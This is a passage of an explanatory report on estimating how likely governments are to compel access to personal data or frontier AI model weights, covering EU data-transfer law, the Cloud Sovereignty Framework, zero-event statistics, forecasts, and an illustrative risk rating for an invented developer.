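Austria's data protection authority refused to let a low likelihood of government access justify transferring personal data to the US. In August 2020 noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, filed 101 complaints against European websites that sent visitors' data to Google or Facebook. In December 2021 the authority found that a health website had broken the GDPR by using Google's web traffic service, Google Analytics. It reasoned that Google was subject to US surveillance demands and that its extra safeguards could not prevent US agencies from accessing the data. Google replied publicly that in more than 15 years of offering the service it had never received the kind of demand that concerned the authority.

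In a second decision, in April 2022, the Austrian authority expressly rejected a risk-based reading. It based this on the GDPR's wording, which adjusts a company's duties to the level of risk in several articles, such as the one on security, but not in the rules on transfers abroad. In its guidance on Google Analytics that year, the French authority likewise told website operators that they could not rely on the low likelihood of a demand as long as access was possible and the foreign law gave inadequate protection.

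Critics consider this standard impossible to meet. In *The “Zero Risk” Fallacy*, Christakis (2024) calls it a misconception that a transfer must be essentially free of risk to be lawful. He wrote for two groups that work on cross-border data, one of which receives funding from companies that depend on such transfers. Wolters Kluwer (2021) published a related legal argument, that Clause 14 itself requires a risk-based assessment. Lawfare published a proposal for a middle course that would combine legal safeguards with a pragmatic assessment of how likely the US is to surveil particular data.

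The footnote to Clause 14 is the critics' best textual support, because it counts past requests as relevant, which they would not be if only the wording of foreign law mattered. The Austrian cases do not settle how to read the footnote, because the complaints concerned transfers made in 2020, before the new clauses existed. But it may support less than the critics want. It lets the parties show that authorities do not apply a law to companies like the importer, but does not clearly let them accept a known 1 per cent chance of unlawful access.

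The Austrian decisions are evidence of what European law permits, but they provide little evidence of how often the US government demands access. A transfer can be unlawful even when access is very unlikely, so a strict ruling is no reason to raise an estimate of how likely access is.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

No known judgment of the Court of Justice decides whether an exporter may rely on a low likelihood of government access. The question has become less pressing for many transfers to the United States because the Commission approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. Exporters no longer need their own transfer impact assessment when they send data to companies that join the framework. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it in September 2025, and the French politician who had brought the challenge appealed to the Court of Justice. If that court annulled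 the framework, exporters would have to go back to transfer impact assessments, and the dispute over relying on a low likelihood would resume.

The dispute is still active in Switzerland. The legal scholars Markus Schefer and Philip Glass argued that public bodies seriously infringe fundamental rights by using Microsoft's cloud, because US authorities can freely reach the data. Rosenthal (2024), in *Eine Replik auf das «Cloud»-Gutachten*, disputed their account of American access but noted that all three accepted a risk-based approach, so they disagree about the facts used to estimate the risk. In November 2025 privatim, the conference of Swiss data protection commissioners, adopted a stricter position. It resolved that public bodies should mostly keep especially sensitive or secret data out of large international providers' online software unless they encrypt the data themselves and hold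 the keys.

In a question published by Kantonsrat Zürich, members of Zurich's cantonal parliament asked whether the canton's analysis still reflected the risks after a US privacy oversight board had shrunk to one member. They also objected that the government had published a likelihood without describing the consequences. Rosenthal's method omits consequences by design, treating every access as equally severe.

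### The Cloud Sovereignty Framework

In October 2025 the European Commission published a different kind of rating, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, for its own purchases of cloud services. It scores how much a supplier depends on countries outside the EU, but not how likely any of them is to demand access. Each supplier receives a level from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives.

| Level | Meaning |
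|---|---|
| 0 | Companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law |
| 1 | EU law formally applies, but is hard to enforce in practice |
| 2 | EU law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain |
| 3 | EU companies have substantial influence, and foreign control is marginal |
| 4 | The EU has full control, with no critical foreign dependency |

A buyer can set a minimum level for each objective and reject any bidder below it. The remaining bidders receive a total score, which counts towards the award.

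| Objective | Weight in the total |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control, including ownership | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

The objective on law and jurisdiction comes closest to covering compelled access. Evaluators consider whether the supplier is subject to foreign laws that apply abroad, such as the US CLOUD Act, and whether foreign authorities can compel access through legal, contractual or technical channels.

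CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers in Europe, criticised the total as an opaque average that could favour large foreign suppliers. The complaint is partly right, because a supplier could score zero on law and jurisdiction and still reach 90 per cent if the buyer set no minimum for that objective. The minimum levels are therefore more informative than the total. A rater who uses the framework should look up the result for law and jurisdiction and the reasons for it.

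The scores also reflect a European buyer's concerns. A supplier at level 4 on every objective would be well protected from American orders but fully exposed to orders from the EU state where it operates. If an American developer stored its weights with that supplier, the perfect score would not measure the risk from the host state.

### What carries over to model weights

European transfer law rarely applies to weights directly. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so exporting some models from the EU might require a transfer impact assessment. But most frontier developers are American and send their weights into Europe.

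The procedure is most useful to a rater where it compares law with practice. If officials have never used a broad statute against a comparable company, and evidence from outside the company confirms this, the record supports a lower estimate than the statute's text alone would suggest. The footnote's tests also work for weights, but they are hard to pass. Only a handful of companies hold frontier weights, and none has held them for many years, so the sector has little experience to corroborate any one developer's record.

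Developers could also adapt Clause 15, which sets out the importer's duties when a government asks for data, and include it in their contracts with cloud hosts. The importer must notify the exporter, or try to obtain a waiver if a gag order forbids it. It must review whether the request is legal, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime. It must also regularly report the number and type of requests it receives. These duties would improve the evidence for later ratings. They would also slightly lower the chance that a host hands over the weights without challenging the request, but they would not stop a state from seizing the weights by force.

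The procedure suits model weights less well where it assumes many separate records. Clause 15 requires the importer to disclose the minimum amount of information permissible, which works when police want one customer's emails out of millions. At level 4, disclosing only part of a weights file isn't a useful option, because most of the file's value depends on having all of it. The closest equivalent is to offer a lower level of access, such as supervised queries.

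Suspending transfers also protects weights much less than it protects records. If the Belgian hospital learns that State X has taken ten patients' letters, it can stop sending letters and protect its other patients. But when a developer learns of a successful demand, the state already has that model's weights, and the developer can protect only models it hasn't yet stored there. An assessment that relies on reacting to the first request is therefore too weak for weights.

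For the same reason, a developer should not copy Zurich's limit on acceptable risk. The canton approves a cloud service without a separate government decision if the chance of access would take more than 100 years to reach 90 per cent. datenrecht, a Swiss legal site, converts this to a risk of about 10 per cent over five years. A 3 per cent chance of losing a frontier model's weights within three years would pass, because at that rate the chance would take about 227 years to reach 90 per cent. That risk may be tolerable for a canton's office files, but a developer might reasonably refuse it for the asset its business depends on.

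Rosenthal's method of multiplying probabilities can also be applied to model weights. A rater could estimate the chance that a host state wants a copy, that it then uses its powers to get one, that neither a court nor the developer's home state stops it, and that it can read the file. With invented values of 10, 20, 50 and 10 per cent over three years, the result is 0.1 per cent. Lawyers and engineers can give reasoned estimates for the last two values. The first is much harder to estimate. Zurich could start from a count of American legal requests, but there is no comparable count of governments that want a model.

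## Estimating a likelihood from few or no cases

A run of years without a handover makes a very high risk implausible, but it fits a risk of zero and a risk of several per cent a year about equally well. Medical statisticians have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a feared side effect, and a rater with no past handovers to count can use their formulas. The formulas are simple, but their assumptions rarely hold for governments.

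### What an empty record rules out

If five developers each held frontier weights for four years, and there was no confirmed case of a government compelling any of them to hand over a copy (level 4), the record would be 20 developer-years with no cases. The real record also has no confirmed cases at this level, but its length is debatable because it depends on which models count as frontier and from what date.

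Let *p* be the chance that a given developer has to hand over a copy of its weights in a given year. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − *p*. If the 20 developer-years are independent and share the same *p*, the chance of no handover in any of them is (1 − *p*)^20. That chance is about one in a million if *p* is 50 per cent, which rules out such a high risk, but it is 36 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent, so the record is consistent with that risk.

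By convention, statisticians draw the line at the value of *p* that would produce an empty record only 5 per cent of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this line for small medical trials. They set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05, where *n* is the number of patients, and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 20 the result is 13.9 per cent a year, which is the 95 per cent upper bound.

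The rule of three gives nearly the same figure by approximating the bound as 3/*n*, which here is 3/20, or 15 per cent. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, say it needs at least 30 observations. With 20, the result is only about one percentage point too high, but the exact formula is just as quick on a calculator.

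The bound means that if *p* were higher than 14 per cent, a record with no cases would be unlikely. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that *p* is below 14 per cent, and it isn't a best guess. Drug regulators use 3/*n* to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are. A rater who reported "14 per cent a year" as the likelihood would make the same mistake of treating an upper bound as an estimate.

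A longer record lowers the bound slowly. Carter and Woolson also use their formula in reverse to plan how many patients a trial needs. By the same method, a rater would need 299 developer-years without a handover, or about 60 years of watching five developers, to lower the bound to 1 per cent a year.

The bound also rises if the rater is bounding several unseen events, such as a handover to each of five states, and wants all the bounds to hold at once. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes a simple correction that replaces 3/*n* with −ln(0.05/*k*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of events. With *k* = 5 and *n* = 20, each bound rises from 15 to 23 per cent.

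### Two best guesses from the same record

A best guess also requires a prior, which describes how plausible each value of *p* was before anyone looked at the record. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. His estimate after *x* events in *n* trials is (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here gives 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent a year. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that gives more weight to values near 0 and 100 per cent. With that prior, the estimate is (*x* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), which here gives 0.5/21, or about 2.4 per cent a year.

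Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, compare the two estimates using Laplace's example of a sun that has risen every day so far. They argue that the disagreement casts doubt on both estimates, since the data are identical and each prior is supposed to express ignorance.

The priors differ in how much imaginary evidence they add. Using Laplace's is equivalent to adding one handover in two developer-years to the record, and using Jeffreys' is equivalent to adding half a handover in one. If there have been no real handovers, the numerator contains only the imaginary ones, so Laplace's estimate stays at nearly double Jeffreys' however long the record grows. After one real handover in 20 developer-years, the estimates would be much closer, at 9.1 per cent for Laplace and 7.1 per cent for Jeffreys.

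| Method | Formula when nothing has happened | Result for 20 developer-years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 95% upper bound | 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) | 13.9% | Carter and Woolson |
| Rule of three | 3/*n* | 15% | Eypasch and colleagues |
| Laplace | 1/(*n* + 2) | 4.5% | Martin and colleagues |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 2.4% | Martin and colleagues |
| Quigley and colleagues | 2/(5*n*) | 2% | Quigley and colleagues |

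The last method minimizes the largest expected error. It gives about the same answer here as Jeffreys' method, but this isn't independent confirmation, since both use the same 20 years without a case.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that both standard priors are unrealistic for rare events, because each puts half of its probability on values of *p* above 50 per cent. A rater using either one would start from the view that a typical developer has an even chance each year of being compelled to give access to its weights. Laplace made a similar point about his own formula when he wrote that someone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will rise again than the count of past sunrises alone could justify. A rater also knows things that the count leaves out, such as which laws apply and what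 officials have threatened.

These are all annual figures for one developer. To cover three years, a rater could compound Laplace's 4.5 per cent to get 13 per cent. The exact figure under Laplace's prior is 3/24, or 12.5 per cent, because each further year without a case would lower the estimate. The chance that at least one of the five developers hands over a copy next year is 5/26, or about 19 per cent, which is roughly four times the chance for a single developer. A headline about "AI companies" can therefore give a much higher figure than a rating of one company, even if both use the same estimate.

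### Handovers that never become public

The calculation so far has assumed that every handover would become known. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. The 20 developer-years measure how many developers were observed and for how long, but not how thoroughly anyone looked for handovers.

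Suppose that half of all handovers would become known. A handover then appears in the record with probability *p*/2 a year, and solving (1 − *p*/2)^20 = 0.05 gives a bound of about 28 per cent, twice the original. More generally, the rater divides 13.9 per cent by the share of handovers that would become known. If only one in five would, the bound is 70 per cent. If fewer than about one in seven would, the result exceeds 100 per cent, so the record puts no upper limit on *p*.

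Drug-safety specialists use a cruder adjustment. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* proposes repeating a calculation with the number of reported cases multiplied by up to 10. This doesn't work when no cases have been reported, because the result is still zero, so the rater has to adjust the bound instead of the count.

### Developers who face the same government

Carter and Woolson assume independent patients. Five American developers are not independent, because one administration decides whether to compel any of them. If it would treat them all alike, each year counts as one observation, and the 20 developer-years become four observations. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53 per cent a year. The rule of three would give 75 per cent, so it is no longer a reliable approximation.

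Assuming complete dependence is too pessimistic, because officials do distinguish between developers. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic and signed a contract with OpenAI within the same week. A rater can account for partial dependence by dividing the 20 developer-years by the design effect, a correction that the statistician Leslie Kish popularised for surveys. Here the design effect is 1 + 4*r*, where *r* is the correlation between developers in the same year and 4 is the number of other developers. An *r* of 0.5 leaves about 6.7 effective observations and an upper bound of 36 per cent. Nobody can measure *r* from a record with no events, so the rater has to choose a value and state that it is an assumption.

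Successive years are not independent either, because a president who has no interest in seizing weights one year will probably have none the next. If two presidents held office during the four years and each had a settled policy, the record might contain only two independent observations.

### Years that no longer count in full

The formulas also require *p* to stay constant. Martin and colleagues state this condition for their own model, which does not allow the experiment to change between trials. For frontier models, *p* has probably changed a great deal. Defence ministries had little use for the chatbots of 2022, but by 2026 US forces were reportedly using one in strikes on Iran. Years without a case from a period when no state wanted the weights are therefore weak evidence about the risk when several states do.

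One remedy is to give older years less weight. If the latest year counts in full and each earlier year counts half as much as the one after it, the four years count as 1.875 years. Five developers then provide about 9.4 developer-years, which gives an upper bound of 27 per cent and a Laplace estimate of 8.8 per cent. If a change of government or a war has made everything before the latest year irrelevant, only five developer-years remain and the upper bound is 45 per cent.

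The halving rule is arbitrary, so it helps to try several rules. A rater should also choose the date of any break for a reason that does not depend on the result. A rater could defend starting a new period at the first explicit threat against a developer, but not starting one just after an awkward case to keep the record empty.

| Assumption about the 20 developer-years | 95% upper bound per year |
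|---|---|
| Independent, unchanged and fully reported | 14% |
| Half of handovers become known | 28% |
| One in five handovers becomes known | 70% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between developers | 36% |
| Developers completely dependent | 53% |
| Each earlier year counts half as much as the next | 27% |
| Only the latest year counts | 45% |
| Developers completely dependent, and half of handovers become known | No bound |

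The last row is plausible for a state that issues secret orders. In that case the record is almost useless, so the estimate has to come from other evidence.

### How little silence proves

The same issue arises in a narrower form when a rater asks whether a handover has already happened in secret. Bayes' rule, which Winkler and colleagues write out for a medical test, gives the answer. Suppose the rater thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a government had issued an order for the weights during the past year. Suppose also that such an order would have an 80 per cent chance of staying secret. There are two ways to hear nothing:

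- The government issued an order and it stayed secret, with probability 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.
- The government issued no order, with probability 0.95.

Given a year without news, the chance of an order is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.95), or about 4 per cent. This is about one percentage point lower than the earlier estimate.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed 80 per cent chance that an order stays secret. If that chance were only 20 per cent, the absence of any reported order would lower the estimate from 5 to about 1 per cent. Secrecy rules vary from one legal power to another, so a rater should do this calculation separately for each. Many gag orders also expire. If the chance that an order is still secret falls to 30 per cent after three years, and no order from the first year has come to light by then, the estimate for that year falls to about 1.6 per cent. A lack of reports can therefore be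 stronger evidence that no order was made when the year in question is further in the past, although older years are a worse guide to future risk.

*Missing data as data* uses burglary to show how silence differs from a denial. If 99 per cent of a city's residents report that they have had no burglary, burglaries there are probably rare, provided the residents are truthful. If only 10 per cent report this and the others do not reply, the count is still zero, but it is much weaker evidence that burglaries are rare. Developers are mostly like the residents who did not reply, since none is known to publish a dated statement that it has never been compelled to hand over its weights. Such statements from four of the five developers would be more informative than several more years of silence.

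### The choice of reference class

A rater can look beyond AI companies for a longer record, but every past case resembles a demand for weights in only some ways.

Encryption keys and source code resemble model weights in that each is a small secret file that gives access to much more. Lavabit eventually surrendered its keys, while the Justice Department raised the idea of demanding Apple's source code but never pursued it. In both cases, however, investigators wanted evidence about a particular person, and a state that wants a model's capabilities may push harder. Public cases also overrepresent companies that resisted, so counting them probably understates how often the state succeeds.

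Wartime seizures of industry are closer in motive, because the state wanted what the company could produce. The US government took over dozens of plants, mines and transport companies during the Second World War. But most of those seizures were responses to labour disputes, and the owners usually got their property back. A state may demand model weights from a developer that has no labour dispute, and the developer cannot take the weights back once the state has copied them.

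The table shows how much the choice can change the estimate. The counts in the second and third rows are invented, and the estimates use Jeffreys' formula.

| Reference class | Events | Company-years | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 0 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Technology companies holding keys or source code | 2 | 400 | 0.6% |
| Large industrial companies in wartime | 30 | 300 | 10% |

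The highest estimate is about 16 times the lowest. None of the formulas would warn a rater who had picked the wrong row.

Part of the gap disappears if the rater accounts for how each class differs from the case being rated. The wartime figure applies only in a war of similar scale. If the chance of such a war next year is 10 per cent, the wartime figure adds about 1 percentage point to the annual estimate, and the rater then adds the peacetime risk. The rater may need to raise the figure for keys, because most companies in that class had nothing a defence ministry wanted.

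Some reference classes include cases of government control that involved no compulsion. *Will the US government control the first AGI* looks for a historical pattern in who controlled important innovations, and defines control as the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. A government can have that ability because it paid for the project from the beginning. Such a case should raise the estimate of government involvement in advanced AI, but it is not evidence that a state will compel a private developer.

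The rater can combine evidence from more than one class. *Zero failure data* (Atwood, 2014) reviews how engineers rate equipment that has never failed, and one approach is to borrow data from similar equipment. The borrowed figure becomes the prior, and the rater decides how many developer-years of evidence it counts as. Suppose the borrowed risk is 1 per cent a year. If the rater counts it as 100 developer-years, it is equivalent to one event in 100, and adding the 20 developer-years without a case gives 1/120, or about 0.8 per cent. If the rater counts it as only 10 developer-years, it is equivalent to 0.1 events in 10, and the result is 0.1/30, or about 0.3 per cent. The less the rater trusts the borrowed figure, the more the years without a case lower the estimate.

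Winkler and colleagues apply this method to a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. An older agent had caused a serious reaction in 0.15 per cent of patients, and none of the first 167 patients who received the new one had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent for the new agent's risk. Using the old agent's risk as a prior worth 28 patients, they reach a best estimate of 0.022 per cent. Model weights have no such obvious predecessor with a measured risk, so a rater should show the results from at least two reference classes and explain what each has in common with the case.

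### Breaking the event into steps

Atwood describes another option, which is to split an event that has never happened into parts that have. Rosenthal's method for cloud data does this with many conditions. For an order from the developer's home state, three steps are enough to show the principle:

1. The state demands a copy of the weights, by an order or a credible threat.
2. The developer surrenders, or contests the demand and fails to stop it in time.
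3. The state actually receives a copy that it can read.

The rater estimates each of the three probabilities assuming the earlier steps have happened, then multiplies them. For the second step, the rater estimates how likely a court is to support the kind of demand the state would make. Rozenshtein's analysis, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), shows how much this likelihood depends on what the government demands.

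Suppose, using invented values, that a developer has a 30 per cent chance of surrendering at once and, if it fights, a 50 per cent chance of losing or of winning too late. The second step then has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 per cent. Suppose also that 90 per cent of demands that get this far end with a readable copy, and that the state settles for less in the rest. The chance that a demand leads to a handover is then 0.65 × 0.9, or about 59 per cent.

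A threat is evidence only about the first step, the demand. Suppose that in the illustrative record one government had threatened once to demand a copy and then dropped the matter. With the threat counted as one demand in 20 developer-years, Jeffreys' formula puts the chance of a demand at 1.5/21, or 7.1 per cent a year. Multiplying by 59 per cent gives a 4.2 per cent chance of a handover. Ignoring the threat because nothing came of it would give 2.4 per cent × 0.59, or about 1.4 per cent, so counting it as a demand triples the estimate. Entering it as a completed handover would give 7.1 per cent.

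The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic in February 2026 should count for less in a level 4 rating than this invented threat, because the Pentagon wanted wider use of the model, not its weights. It shows that officials are willing to threaten a developer with compulsion, which is only part of the first step. Anthropic's refusal is separate evidence about the second step, but it is also weak, because a company might resist a change to its contract and still obey a formal order backed by a prison term.

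Each step needs a best estimate, not an upper bound. Quigley and colleagues warn that multiplying upper bounds compounds their pessimism, so the product is far more extreme than the 95 per cent label suggests. A bound can even push the answer in the wrong direction. The newborn daughter of one of Winkler's co-authors was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Calculating with the rule-of-three bound on the test's false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder, while the best estimate of that rate gave 5.3 per cent. The bound was meant to be cautious, but it made the positive result look more likely to be a false alarm. Similarly, a rater who assumes a high rate of empty threats will underestimate how dangerous the next threat is.

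A war could make a demand more likely, a judge more deferential and the developer's staff more willing to help. The rater should therefore calculate the probability of the whole chain separately for war and peace before averaging, as with Rosenthal's scenarios.

### What forecasters can add

The first step has the least data, so a rater may ask experts about it. In a structured forecast, the organiser writes a question with a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. Participants give probabilities privately, often see the others' reasons, and may revise their figures before the organiser combines them. This reduces the influence of the most senior or talkative participant.

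How the organiser combines the answers can matter as much as who gives them. Suppose five experts put the chance of a demand at 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 20 per cent. Their average is 5.7 per cent, but the median, the middle answer, is 2 per cent. Most of the average comes from the expert who answered 20 per cent, who may be alarmist or may know something the others don't. The rater should report the spread and ask that expert for reasons.

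*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, is one of several public forecasts relevant to compelled access. Participants estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire a highly advanced system, labelled AIR-10. Forecasters gave 28 per cent on average and subject experts 40 per cent, with an average 90 per cent interval from 11 to 61 per cent. Participants also divided this probability among five routes, including a consortium, a contractor and a government laboratory.

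On the forecasting site Metaculus, 82 people answered the question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, which opened in June 2025. Another question, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, had only two forecasters, so its figures are little more than two opinions.

| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | A US-led project builds AIR-10 by legally compelling a private company | 3% |
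| IAPS | A US-led project builds AIR-10 through a nationalised company | 4% |
| Metaculus, 82 forecasters | The US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% |
| Metaculus, two forecasters | "Hard nationalisation" of any frontier AI company before 2030 | 40% |
| Metaculus, two forecasters | "Soft nationalisation" of any frontier AI company before 2030 | 75% |

None of these is an estimate of level 4 access. The 3 per cent figure looks closest, but it requires the project to succeed in building a particular system, and a state could compel a developer to hand over its weights without building one. The other forecasts mostly concern level 5. They also apply to any company and would count control that the government takes by agreement. A single adjective accounts for the gap between 40 and 75 per cent, which supports The Cairo Review's complaint that the word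 "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

Raters can still use forecasts to find contradictions in their estimates. Suppose a rater accepts the 20 per cent forecast and believes that half of those cases would involve compulsion. This implies a 10 per cent chance of compelled level 5 access to some American company before 2029. Compelled access at level 4 or above must be at least as likely for the same companies and period, so a rater who had put it at 2 per cent would have to change one of the figures.

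There is a little evidence on how well such forecasts perform. *Anthropic and the Department of War*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), reports that shortly before the Pentagon's deadline, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave a 14 per cent chance that Anthropic would comply, 16 per cent to a supply-chain designation and 23 per cent to use of the Defense Production Act. Only the designation happened. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50 per cent each time. Markets did no better on whether the designation would stick. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported odds of about 28 per cent that it would, and an appeals court upheld one of its two versions that September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s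 blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Four connected questions about one dispute are too few to show that forecasters are bad at predicting such disputes, and an event with a 16 per cent chance should happen about one time in six. But traders in these markets knew the parties, the deadline and the threatened penalties, and still rated the wrong penalty as more likely. A forecast about an unspecified demand some years away should therefore have a wider range.

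Secrecy also makes forecasts understate the risk, because a forecasting question can be settled only with public evidence. If a state obtains weights in secret, the organiser will record that nothing happened, and a sensible forecaster allows for this. The forecast therefore covers only handovers that become public. If 80 per cent of handovers would stay secret, a forecast of 1 per cent corresponds to a true likelihood of about 5 per cent.

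Officials who know about a secret plan may bet on it. *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk* (2026), from the US watchdog group POGO, warns that prediction markets reward people for trading on military information. A sudden rise in the odds of an order might therefore reflect inside knowledge, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether it does or whether a rumour or one large bet caused it. Before changing the estimate, a rater who sees such a jump should look for a new threat, statute or contract dispute that could explain it.

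## Setting, stating and revising a rating

Larkfield is an invented American developer, one of five with frontier models. The rating below is dated 2 December 2026 and covers 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029. Its figures are judgements that illustrate the method, and another rater could defend different ones.

Larkfield keeps its weights on a training cluster in Texas, with a backup in Ohio. It also serves customers from a rented cloud region in Frankfurt and from a data centre in Abu Dhabi that an Emirati company owns. Weights at both foreign sites stay encrypted even while the model runs. The keys are in Virginia, and the sales staff abroad have no access to them. The Pentagon uses Larkfield's models through the company's own servers, and nobody outside Larkfield has ever received a copy. Every Larkfield share carries one vote.

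The rating covers formal orders and explicit threats, but not copies that police take as evidence. Each figure is the likelihood of access at that level or higher. If a host state seizes the data centre but cannot read the weights, the rater records what the state can do with the model, which is usually level 2. Recording the seizure of a rented building as level 5 would imply that the state also had a copy of the weights.

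### Figures for the United States

The rater puts level 1 at 95 per cent because congressional committees can subpoena a company's documents without a judge's approval, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has already joked about how many forests the coming subpoenas will need.

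The record contains two explicit threats at level 2, but both were part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so the rater counts them as one event. Over the illustrative 20 developer-years, Jeffreys' formula gives 7.1 per cent a year, or 20 per cent over three years. Using only the latest year gives 25 and 58 per cent. The rater settles on a 40 per cent chance of a demand and assumes that half of demands succeed, which gives a 20 per cent chance of access. Adding the 15 per cent chance of access at level 3 or higher, and allowing for some overlap, brings the total to about 30 per cent. If implied pressure also counted, the total would be closer to 80 per cent, because three of the five leading American developers agreed in 2026 to access that may have involved it.

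Compelled inspection (level 3) would probably need a new law. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an agency with the power "to inspect labs", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). But Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and the 67 needed to override a veto, and President Trump has largely rejected calls for regulation. The rater gives such a law a 25 per cent chance of passing and, if it passes, a 30 per cent chance of being used on Larkfield's weights, or 7.5 per cent overall. Existing powers add 5 per cent and the higher levels another 5. The total is about 17 per cent, which the rater lowers to 15 because one crisis could cause all three.

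For level 4 the rater calculates separately for ordinary times and for a crisis, such as a major war.

| | Ordinary times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this scenario | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a demand for a copy or more | 3% | 25% |
| Chance that the demand succeeds | 50% | 80% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.2% | 4.0% |

The total is 5.2 per cent, reported as 5. The range is about 1 to 13 per cent, from setting all five guesses low to setting them all high. As a check, two of the reference classes used earlier give three-year figures of about 7 per cent (frontier developers) and 2 per cent (companies that hold keys or source code).

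For level 5, the rater divides the 10 per cent chance of compelled control, derived earlier from a Metaculus forecast, equally among the five developers, which gives 2 per cent each. Larkfield has no cheap controlling share of the kind Porcaro describes, and the government would have to pay close to full value, so the rater halves Larkfield's figure to 1 per cent.

### Figures for the two host states

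The European Commission sent binding requests for information to dozens of companies in the first month of its new powers, so level 1 is again about 95 per cent. The rater gives a 35 per cent chance that the Commission will order an evaluation of a Larkfield model, and a one in three chance that such an evaluation would extend to the weights. That makes level 3 about 12 per cent. If one such inspection in 20 let officials copy the file without help, the chance of a copy would be 0.6 per cent. The chance of a German seizure of readable weights adds 0.1 percentage points.

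The United Arab Emirates has no comparable procedure and no published record, so most of the figures for it are guesses. The rater assumes a 4 per cent chance that the state seizes the servers and a 10 per cent chance that it can then defeat the encryption and read the weights, which together give 0.4 per cent. The rater also assumes a 3 per cent chance that the state threatens the company directly and a 10 per cent chance that such a threat succeeds, which adds 0.3 percentage points. The total of 0.7 per cent matches Europe's, but it depends heavily on the guesses. A 10 per cent chance of seizure and a 60 per cent chance of defeating the encryption would give 6 per cent from seizure alone.

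### The complete rating

Severity in this table means harm to Larkfield. A minor event takes up staff time. A moderate event exposes secrets or weakens control over who uses the model. In a serious event, the company permanently loses control of a model or faces heavy penalties. A critical event threatens the company's survival. Confidence is high where there are many recent cases, medium where the law is public but there are few cases, and low where there are no cases or where cases could be kept secret.

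| State | Level | Likelihood (range) | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 1 | 95% (85–99) | Minor | High |
| | 2 | 30% (15–55) | Moderate | Medium |
| | 3 | 15% (5–35) | Moderate | Low |
| | 4 | 5% (1–13) | Serious | Low |
| | 5 | 1% (0.2–3) | Critical | Low |
| EU and Germany | 1 | 95% (85–99) | Minor | High |
| | 2 | 35% (15–60) | Minor | Medium |
| | 3 | 12% (4–30) | Moderate | Medium |
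| | 4 | 0.7% (0.1–2) | Serious | Medium |
| | 5 | Below 0.1% (0–0.3) | Critical | Medium |
| UAE | 1 | 40% (10–80) | Minor | Low |
| | 2 | 10% (2–35) | Moderate | Low |
| | 3 | 3% (0.5–15) | Serious | Low |
| | 4 | 0.7% (0.1–8) | Critical | Low |
| | 5 | 0.1% (0–2) | Critical | Low |

Emirati access is more severe at levels 3 and 4 because Larkfield might also break American export law by granting it. If the three states acted independently, the chance that at least one obtained a copy would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.993 × 0.993, or about 6 per cent, and the United States would account for most of that.

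### When people disagree about severity

Larkfield's severity column reflects its own interests. Other people would grade the same events differently, and some would welcome them.

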